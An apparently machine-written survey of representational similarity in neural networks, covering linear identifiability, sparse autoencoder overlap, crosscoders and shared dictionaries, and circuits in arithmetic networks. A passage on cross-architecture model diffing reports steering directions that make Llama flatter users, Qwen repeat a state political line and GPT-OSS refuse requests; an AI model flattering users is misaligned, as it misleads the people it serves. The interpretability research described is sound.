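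The two networks can differ in width or depth. When their depths differ, the matches for one layer's units may be spread over several neighbouring layers of the other network. The main theorems cover plain stacks of layers with ReLU or softplus, and Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to carry over to convolutional and recurrent networks and to other nonlinearities.

### The saw-tooth pattern

The name zippering comes from an experiment in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. The experiment compared several copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of training data. Each layer used softplus followed by random noise, to imitate biological neurons. Yamins and Nayebi describe the networks as trained to categorise images, but the original paper reports contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell images apart without labels.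 The researchers fitted linear maps between copies on 8,000 images and tested them on another 2,000.

Before the softplus, the maps predicted one copy's weighted sums closely from another's at every layer. After the softplus, the fit was only moderate, especially in the middle layers, but it recovered at the next layer's weighted sums.

Yamins and Nayebi explain the drop by saying that the units are used, so the nonlinearity has a real effect and makes the copies less similar. The next layer's weights then discard the differences specific to each seed. They must discard some information, because weights that kept all of it could not improve a linear fit.

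But the drop is also evidence against a one-to-one match in these networks. If each unit had an exact partner before the softplus, the two would still be equal after it, and a linear map would fit just as well. In the same study, undoing the softplus, applying a linear map and then redoing the softplus predicted activations much better than a linear map alone. This suggests that the map has to mix units, since a map that only paired them would gain little from the extra steps. Soft matching, which pairs units, gave the worst predictions. A seven-layer network trained on a million examples did not do substantially better than the three-step method, so few differences remained for a more flexible map to explain.

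These results are consistent with the theorems, because the linear match before the softplus was close but not perfect. They show that many units can lack a good one-to-one match even when successive layers match closely under linear maps. Yet Khosla and Williams found that units in trained networks align better than chance. To reconcile the two findings, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* proposes a class of maps between one-to-one and general linear maps, which would mix units only within certain subspaces.

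### What can match in a transformer

Yamins and Nayebi find that, in transformers, a linear match around an MLP layer can force the layer's units to match one-to-one. In attention layers, whole heads can match, but their internal coordinates need not. A head's attention weights depend on dot products between its queries and keys, so transforming the queries and compensating in the keys can leave the weights unchanged.

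A linear match can also spread from layer to layer through the residual stream, but the stream's individual coordinates need not correspond, which is consistent with McCann having to rotate one Pythia copy's stream to fit another's. Yamins and Nayebi use this result to reinterpret a negative finding in vision transformers by Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025). They argue that testing single coordinates in the residual stream misses matches that exist elsewhere in the network.

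GPT-2's MLP neurons are at a point in the network where a linear match could force a one-to-one match, yet only a few percent of them recur across seeds. Perhaps the linear matches there are too inexact, or many of the neurons are redundant or rarely used. GPT-2 also uses GELU, which the main theorems do not cover.

### When equal outputs guarantee a linear match

Zippering starts from a linear match at the last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give conditions under which two models with identical outputs must have one. Their theorem covers models that give label y on input x the probability

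p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the activation vector just before the final linear layer and g(y) is a vector of weights for each label. Most image classifiers have this form, as do GPT-2 and similar language models, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

The proof takes only a few lines. Dividing the probabilities of two labels cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

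log(p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x)

If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x). This is one linear equation relating f(x) to f′(x). If both have M coordinates, M such pairs of labels give M equations. Collecting the differences between label vectors as the columns of matrices L and L′ gives

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x)

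For example, with two coordinates and the labels cat, dog and fish, the odds of cat against dog and of cat against fish are enough.

The last step works only if L and L′ are invertible, which requires at least M + 1 labels whose vectors point in sufficiently varied directions. GPT-2 has enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 coordinates, but the original AlexNet has only 1,000 classes for the 4,096 units before its final layer. Two classifiers like AlexNet could give identical probabilities even if no linear map converts one's representations into the other's.

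Roeder and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. They measured the average canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other and 0 when they are unrelated. The last hidden layers were more strongly correlated across the models than three earlier layers. This fits a theorem that covers only the last layer, although the four models differ in width and do not have identical outputs. In smaller image models, the correlation rose with training data and network size.

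### When nearly equal outputs do not

Two trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They measure the difference in probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Minimising the usual training loss for classifiers and language models amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the data.

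Their proof constructs two models in which the inputs for each label form a cluster near that label's vector. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, so that a cluster has different neighbours in each. Both models give almost all the probability to the same label. On a picture of a cat, one might give the tiny remainder mostly to dog and the other mostly to ship. As the label vectors grow longer, this remainder shrinks and the KL divergence approaches zero, but the clusters stay where they are:

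| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two coordinates before the final layer. In one classifier, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a canonical correlation of only 0.55. Equally good models can therefore arrange their classes differently. But the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close, and this pair is not evidence that models with nearly identical outputs differ this way in practice. Squeezing ten classes into two dimensions also makes the choice of neighbours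 unusually important. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations.

Comparing logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before they become probabilities, is stricter and does provide a guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small enough average difference in logits forces a high canonical correlation. Differences between unlikely labels show up in the logits but barely affect KL divergence.

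KL divergence can limit the logit difference only if no probability falls below some minimum τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is at most about 23,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful in practice.

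The difference matters in distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to match the teacher's probabilities under KL divergence and others to match its logits. The two groups had similar accuracies, at 48.0 and 49.3 percent, but the canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for students trained with KL divergence and 0.76 for those trained on logits. On artificial bird pictures, a linear classifier could recognise 33 attributes, such as crest colour, from the teacher's activations. With activations from students trained with KL divergence, such a classifier did only slightly better than chance, while with the best students trained on logits its accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. However, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the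 teacher in KL divergence here, so part of their advantage may come from easier training.

### Linear matches in earlier layers

Results of this kind cover only the last layer before the output. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend them to earlier layers by limiting how much the rest of the network may distort distances. Suppose the layers after a given point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and training always leads to the same outputs. The activations at that point then match across training runs up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

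c·Δ·√(2L + L²)

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. If L is zero, the match is exact. But the bound grows quickly, since a distortion of only 1 percent already allows an error of 0.14 times cΔ, and 10 percent allows 0.46. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, though they note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

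They also use independent component analysis (ICA) to get from a linear match to a one-to-one match without relying on kinks. ICA looks for directions along which the data vary independently. If x1 and x2 are independent and not normally distributed, ICA can recover both from the rotated network C, up to their order, sign and scale. Nelson and colleagues prove that after ICA is applied to two nearly matching representations, they differ only by a small error and the order and signs of their components. In their experiments, ICA removed much of the remaining linear mismatch between pretrained models. The components it pairs are directions in activation space, so neither network needs to have a unit for them.

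## Shared feature dictionaries for several models

Only a few percent of GPT-2's neurons recur in copies trained from different random seeds, but models can share a feature without having matching neurons for it. Researchers therefore also match the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE feature can combine any number of neurons, and SAEs can also describe the residual stream.

A researcher can train a separate SAE on each model and pair the features afterwards, or train one dictionary on several models at once, so that each feature has the same number in every model. Transferring a trained SAE to another model with a linear map, as Chen and colleagues did, also keeps the numbering, but all the features come from the first model. Separate SAEs can learn different features even when the models represent the same ones, while joint training can make models look more alike than they are,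 because it rewards similarity between them.

### Two dictionaries of the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose measured how much disagreement comes from the SAEs themselves. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero, while older SAEs use an L1 penalty on the total activation.

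Paulo and Belrose then used an assignment algorithm to match each feature with a different partner in the other SAE, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, 42 percent of the features were shared. Allowing several features to have the same partner hardly changed this figure.

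Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, down to 30 percent with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Keeping more features active on each input also lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported overlaps above 90 percent.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful division of activation space, but not a complete list of the features that a model uses.

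Comparisons between models need a baseline, which is the overlap between two SAEs of the same model. Suppose SAEs of two different models share 30 percent of their features, while two SAEs of the same model share 42 percent. Only the drop from 42 to 30 is evidence that the models differ. If mismatches due to SAE training were independent of mismatches due to the models, the models would have about 30/42, or 71 percent, of their features in common. That estimate would be too high if SAEs find shared features more reliably than other features. The baseline should use the same dictionary size, sparsity and amount of training as the comparison between models, because each affects the overlap.

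### Pairing features across models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether two models arrange their features in similar ways, even if many features have no exact counterpart. They paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own, using 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of text in their main experiments. They then discarded pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest activations, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20 percent of the pairs.

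For these pairs, they made one table per model, with each feature's decoder direction in its own row, and compared the tables using two measures. SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each table and computes their average canonical correlation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each model and compares how those distances rank in the two models.

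Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Shuffling the pairs brought both below 0.01. SVCCA is unaffected by any invertible linear map between the directions it keeps, but RSA depends on the distances between features. A linear map can therefore align much of the two sets of directions, although features that are close together in one model are often farther apart in the other.

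Features on a single topic sometimes matched better. Between two Pythia models, 24 pairs of emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs within the group. Country features scored 0.72 in the same comparison. But between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, country features scored only 0.39, which was not reliably better than the shuffled average of 0.17.

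All these scores cover only the minority of features that passed the filters, so they don't show that the whole feature spaces are alike. The scores do reflect something the models learned, because SAEs of a Pythia-70M with random weights had very little similarity to SAEs of the trained model, and only about 1 percent of the feature pairs passed the filters.

The baseline from a single model is harder to interpret, because the quality of the dictionaries can affect the score more than the choice of models does. Two SAEs of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 at the same layer, well below the 0.70 between the two Gemma models. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the low score can't reflect a difference between models. These SAEs had trained on only 100 million tokens, while the public SAEs used in the main Pythia experiments had trained on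 about 8 billion, and only 2 to 4 percent of pairs passed the filters. In a one-layer model trained on simple stories, two SAEs trained from different seeds scored 0.94.

The text used to train an SAE may also affect which features it learns. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on the RedPajama text collection and compared them with public ones trained on the Pile. The two sets were similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 but hardly at all at layers 2 and 4. The public SAEs were also trained on about 80 times as much text, which could explain some of the difference. SAEs trained on equal amounts of RedPajama and OpenWebText gave similarly mixed results. By contrast, changing the text used to pair the features made little difference.

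Starting dictionaries from the same random directions can also inflate the similarity between them, and McCann's may have started this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, had started from the same random seed. Lan and colleagues used SAEs from this collection to compare Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. Because the two models' residual streams are equally wide, their SAEs could have started with the same directions, which may account for some of the similarity.

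### One code and a decoder for each model

Training a single dictionary on both models avoids having to pair two separate ones. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. For the same input, it takes activation xᴬ from model A and xᴮ from model B and computes one set of feature strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᴬ · xᴬ + wᵢᴮ · xᴮ + bᵢ)

Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the same strengths:

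x̂ᴬ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ,  x̂ᴮ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

The directions dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ can have different numbers of coordinates, so the models need not be equally wide. In the version that Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, write out, training minimises

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The last term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. If feature i does not help to reconstruct B, the penalty shrinks dᵢᴮ towards zero. Researchers therefore label features by their relative decoder norm:

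Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 marks a feature as specific to A, a value near 0 marks it as specific to B, and a value near 0.5 marks it as shared. The same method works for more than two sources. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies it to several checkpoints of one model's training, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it to follow features as a model learns a sequence of tasks.

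Relative norm measures how much each model uses a feature but doesn't depend on the feature's direction. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a crosscoder on two small language models: an ordinary "dense" one and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its components. Many features had similar norms in both decoders, but the cosine between their two decoder directions was near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder had overestimated what the models share. But the models were trained separately, so their residual streams could differ by a rotation, and the same feature could easily have perpendicular directions in each.

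Their remedy was to reserve some features as shared and give each the same direction in both models. The resulting crosscoder had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. These counts are hard to interpret because we have no particular reason to expect separately trained models to use the same directions.

### How the L1 penalty hides shared features

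The L1 penalty can also make a shared feature look specific to one model. Suppose that, whenever a feature is active, it contributes a vector of length 1 to A's activation and one of length 0.5 to B's. Its true relative norm is 0.67, so A uses the feature more strongly, but both models have it. If a and b are the fitted lengths, training minimises

(1 − a)² + (0.5 − b)² + λ(a + b)

The solution shortens each contribution by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 1, the fitted lengths are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The relative norm becomes 1, so B appears to lack a feature that it has.

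A second problem arises even when both models use a feature equally. The crosscoder can represent it as one shared feature, with a penalty of λf(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖), or as two features that are active on the same inputs, one for each model, with penalties of λf‖dᴬ‖ and λf‖dᴮ‖. The total is the same in both cases, so the penalty does not favor one shared feature over two specific ones.

Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks the activations in each batch of inputs by fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖), keeps a fixed number of the highest and sets the rest to zero. Kept activations aren't penalized for their size, so B's contribution in the example can stay at 0.5. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the copies would take up two of the kept places instead of one. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) discourages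 such splits in another way. It forces 6 percent of its crosscoder's features to be shared, so that the dictionary doesn't describe common structure only through features specific to one model.

### Universal SAEs in vision

A crosscoder computes its code from the activations of all the models at once, so the code can combine information that no single model has. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) used a stricter design in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. At each training step, they picked one model at random, computed the code from that model's activations alone, and used the code to reconstruct every model's activations. A feature is then useful only if its strength in one model helps predict the activations of the others.

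Researchers trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three vision models. DinoV2 was trained on images alone, SigLIP on images with captions, and a vision transformer (ViT) on labelled images. The dictionary reconstructed each model's activations best from that model's own code, but it also explained some of their variance when the code came from another model.

Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly the three models used each feature with an entropy score, which is 1 when all three activate the feature equally often and 0 when only one does. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1. A second group scored around 0.6, close to the 0.63 expected when two models activate a feature equally often and the third never does.

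Models can use a feature equally often but on different inputs. For the hundred or so features that contributed most to reconstruction, 50 to 80 percent of one model's activations coincided with activations in both other models. For the top 1,000, the averages were only 27 percent for DinoV2, 33 percent for ViT and 34 percent for SigLIP.

Thasarathan and colleagues also found that features that were active in all the models at once more often tended to matter more for reconstruction. The correlation was 0.63 overall and 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 such joint activations. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because their measure of importance uses a feature's average strength, and a feature that is active more often tends to have both a higher average and more joint activations.

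They then compared the universal dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Between 23 and 38 percent of its features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and they suggested that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But their only baseline was random vectors, which had no matches. Two SAEs trained separately on the same model might also overlap little, as Paulo and Belrose found in language models.

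### Looking for differences between Llama and Qwen

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used joint training to find what models do not share. They trained crosscoders with 131,072 features on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers grouped tokens into the smallest spans that covered the same text in both.

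An ordinary crosscoder is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than a feature that helps to reconstruct only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features for Llama only, features for Qwen only and shared features, with the exclusive parts set at 5 percent. They tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts mislabelled as exclusive, and others matched no known concept. In every design they tried, exclusive concepts emerged later in training than shared ones.

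They tested exclusivity by intervention, because real models have no list of true concepts to check against. They fitted a separate linear map between the two models and used it to carry a feature's direction from one to the other. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. Features from the exclusive parts were more likely to receive the highest exclusivity score than the 500 features per model with the most extreme relative norms in an ordinary crosscoder.

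One of Qwen's exclusive features controlled whether it repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account of sensitive events, and one of Llama's increased claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect on its own model and almost no effect on the other model. In a second pair of models, the method found a feature that makes GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted material, which the researchers had not expected.

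Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart of Qwen's feature direction, so Llama could still have the concept behind it. A linear map that fitted badly in that part of the space could also make a feature look exclusive. When they trained the crosscoder from three seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared all three times and the American one twice. They report that most of the features labelled exclusive captured no meaningful difference in behaviour.

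The advantage of dividing the dictionary may be smaller for a model and its finetuned version. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 36 divided crosscoders with 12 ordinary ones on a base model and a version trained to use tools. Reconstruction with the divided crosscoders raised the base model's rate of correct tool use by 6.1 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary ones. A smaller increase is better here because the aim was to isolate what the trained model had gained, but the difference was not statistically significant.

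For such pairs, researchers can also model the difference directly. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained sparse components to reproduce only the change that finetuning for reasoning made to a model's MLP layers. By design, every feature represents part of that change, so researchers don't have to sort features by their norms. Yet about 48 percent looked like ordinary language features, and only 9 percent seemed directly related to the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models.

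### One dictionary for four language models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. On a given piece of text, model m's encoder produces a list of feature strengths aₘ, and the method selects the 128 features with the highest totals in

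Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

Dividing by the length gives the models equal weight. Without this step, Gemma's much larger activations supplied 93 percent of the total.

In half of the training steps, a single randomly chosen model determines which features are selected, so that the dictionary can later work with one model at a time. The loss also includes a cross-reconstruction term, which trains each model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations.

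Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with separate SAEs and three other joint methods, including SPARC, which also selects features jointly. "Loss recovered" in the table is 1 if replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction leaves next-token loss unchanged, and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average activation. The figures are averages over the four models:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
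|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

For the SharedSAE and SPARC figures, each model selected its own features. Poor reconstruction of Gemma accounts for much of the shortfall in the last two rows.

SharedSAE's features also behaved similarly across the models. When 128 features were selected for each model separately, about 59 were common to all four. With only those 59, the dictionary explained 0.725 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.746 it explained with the same number of each model's strongest features. For a typical feature, 31.5 of the 50 places in the text where it was most active were the same in all four models, compared with 13.5 for separate SAEs whose features were paired by their best correlations. Some of this gain must come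 from using a single dictionary, because separately trained dictionaries differ even when the model is the same.

Another of the paper's comparisons is less fair. SharedSAE explained 0.749 of one model's variance from another model's feature strengths, and it did better than a linear map between the raw activations for every pair of models. But SharedSAE used the joint selection, which depends partly on the model being predicted, and rescaled the strengths using that model's own activations, while the linear map used neither.

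### Whether training finds the match or imposes it

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Ognev and colleagues removed the cross-reconstruction term. They used an earlier version of the setup with less data, so the figures are not comparable with those above:

| | With the term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, relative to separate SAEs | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Variance explained from another model's strengths | 0.602 | 0.042 |
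| Typical correlation between models | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| Overlap in the 50 strongest activations | 20 | 10 |

The two dictionaries reconstruct their own models' activations equally well, so the activations alone don't favour the more closely matched one. Training imposes the match in the sense that the added term favours it. However, adding the term did not make reconstruction worse, as it would have if aligned features described the individual models badly. This is good evidence that a shared description of these models exists, but not that it is the only good one or the one that each model uses.

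Selecting features jointly can also produce agreement by itself, because it makes the same features active in every model. SPARC's features had a typical overlap of 34 out of 50 with joint selection, but zero when each model selected its own. Ognev and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences in how much of the dictionary each model uses, rather than to differences in what the features mean. Whatever the cause, the drop could not have been detected from the joint-selection score alone.

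Features with the same number do not necessarily have the same meaning either. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to study how five languages have changed over time. The crosscoders received groups of sentences, one from each language, that had similar lengths but unrelated meanings. They still assigned every feature a direction in each language.

As a control, a researcher could train a "null" crosscoder on such mismatched inputs, shuffling the texts so that each activation from A is paired with one from B on an unrelated passage. Neither model's activations would then help to predict the other's, so a sound method should label almost every feature as specific to one model. The number of features it still labelled as shared would show how many the method produces by itself. Replacing one model with a copy that has random weights would test how much of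 the match comes from the text rather than from what the models have learned. Lan and colleagues ran this control for separate SAEs, but a joint dictionary needs its own version because its training rewards agreement.

Adding a new model to a finished dictionary partly tests whether the model shares the dictionary's features. Ognev and colleagues froze SharedSAE and trained only an encoder and decoder for the new model. When they held out each of the four original models in turn and added it later, the shared dictionary explained on average 97.9 percent as much of that model's variance as the model's own SAE did. For Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different developer, the figure was 101 percent. The existing features can therefore describe models that weren't used to choose them. But the new encoder learns partly from the features that the original models select, so these results show that the new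 model contains the necessary information, not that it would have divided that information into the same features.

Interventions test whether shared features have the same effect in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that causes Llama to flatter the user, found the shared features closest to it and combined their Qwen directions into a new vector. Steering Qwen with this vector produced similar flattery. The original direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any single feature, so the test did not simply reuse a feature the crosscoder had already matched.

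In SharedSAE, steering with the same feature moved all four models towards the same concept, and the words that a feature promoted overlapped across models far more than those promoted by mismatched features. But features that detected particular tokens never worked for steering. Ognev and colleagues also scored how well each feature reflected the model's input and how strongly it affected the output. The average correlation between models was only 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. The models may detect the same property but use it differently, which is why some researchers extend dictionaries from single features to whole circuits.

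## Circuits in small networks trained on arithmetic

To show that two networks run the same computation, a researcher has to know how each one gets its answers. This is rarely possible for a large model, but researchers have analyzed small networks trained on arithmetic in enough detail to write down the formulas they compute.

### Adding numbers as angles

A common test task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: whenever the total reaches some number p, it starts again from zero. With p = 12, 10 + 5 = 3. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained to add modulo 113 turned each number into angles and added the angles. At frequency k, a whole number, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and two trigonometric identities give the angle of the sum:

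cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

For example, in 10 + 5 modulo 12 at frequency 1, each step is 30 degrees. The number 10 becomes 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 5 becomes 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is 3 on the clock.

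The answer 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. A second frequency helps separate them. At frequency 5, each step is 150 degrees, so 3 scores 1 again while 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the two sets of scores are added, 3 totals 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 5, each total 1. With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the correct answer would lead by just 0.0015, which plausibly explains why trained networks use several frequencies.

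### One family of solutions, chosen differently by each seed

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this account from addition to groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects, in which any two combine into another and each has an inverse that undoes it. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. Every finite group has a limited number of basic, or "irreducible", representations. For modular addition, most of these are rotations, one for each frequency.

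Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine operations a and b in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU units multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. The output layer scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

When c is correct, the product in the third step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the example above.

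The two architectures were an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units and a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. The seven groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the reorderings of five and of six objects, and the even reorderings of five objects. Each combination of group and architecture had four seeds, except the MLP trained on reorderings of five objects, which had 50.

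They examined one of the five-object networks in detail. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of two representations: "sign", a single number that is 1 or −1, and "standard", which uses four-by-four matrices. Of the 128 hidden units, 7 handled sign, 119 handled standard and 2 were always off. The two predicted traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the output scores, and removing the rest did not raise the loss. Removing the standard matrix product from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the loss from guessing evenly among the 120 answers (4.79).

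The evidence for matrix multiplication is weaker. The product ρ(ab) explained only 11 percent of the variance of the standard units, while the separate input matrices explained 77 percent. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU units could do the multiplication for one-dimensional representations such as sign, but not for higher-dimensional ones.

Across the 50 seeds, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often, three others less often, and never the largest. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. They consistently learned sign first, but did not learn the others strictly in order of size. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks show "weak universality", because they all draw on one family of solutions, but not "strong universality", because different seeds lead to different members of that family.

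Over the whole group, the entries of different irreducible representations are uncorrelated. If two networks learned no representation in common, and their embeddings contained only entries of their learned representations, a linear map between the embeddings would explain none of the variance and their CKA would be zero, even though both networks would follow the same three steps.

### Two explanations of the same networks

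Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture on reorderings of five and six objects in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in place 5. A hidden unit adds one contribution from each input, and these contributions cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to the unit's coset. With five objects there are 25 combinations of object and place, which together identify every reordering.

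Stander and colleagues found that over 99 percent of the hidden units in 228 networks showed some concentration on cosets. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent, as the coset account predicts. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they say the matrix account does not predict. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for sign, and they attribute the apparent representations to the cosets.

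*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reconciled the two accounts by finding structure both had missed. Each representation a network learns permutes a small set of vectors. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A unit's weights are projections of such vectors onto one direction, so the unit belongs to a single representation and is also constant on cosets. The full circuit needs a unit for every ordered pair of vectors, or 25 units for the standard representation.

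This partly explains why networks trained from different random seeds learned some representations more often than others. Another representation also uses four-by-four matrices, but its smallest set has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 units. That leaves only 28 of the layer's 128 units for anything else, and networks learned this representation less often.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without running the network on every pair of inputs. If the explanation is right, the program can use the network's structure to check it faster. Of 100 networks they trained on reorderings of five objects, the program guaranteed nearly 100 percent accuracy for about half and gave no guarantee for most of the rest. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for testing every pair. A similar program based on cosets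 alone gave no guarantee for any network.

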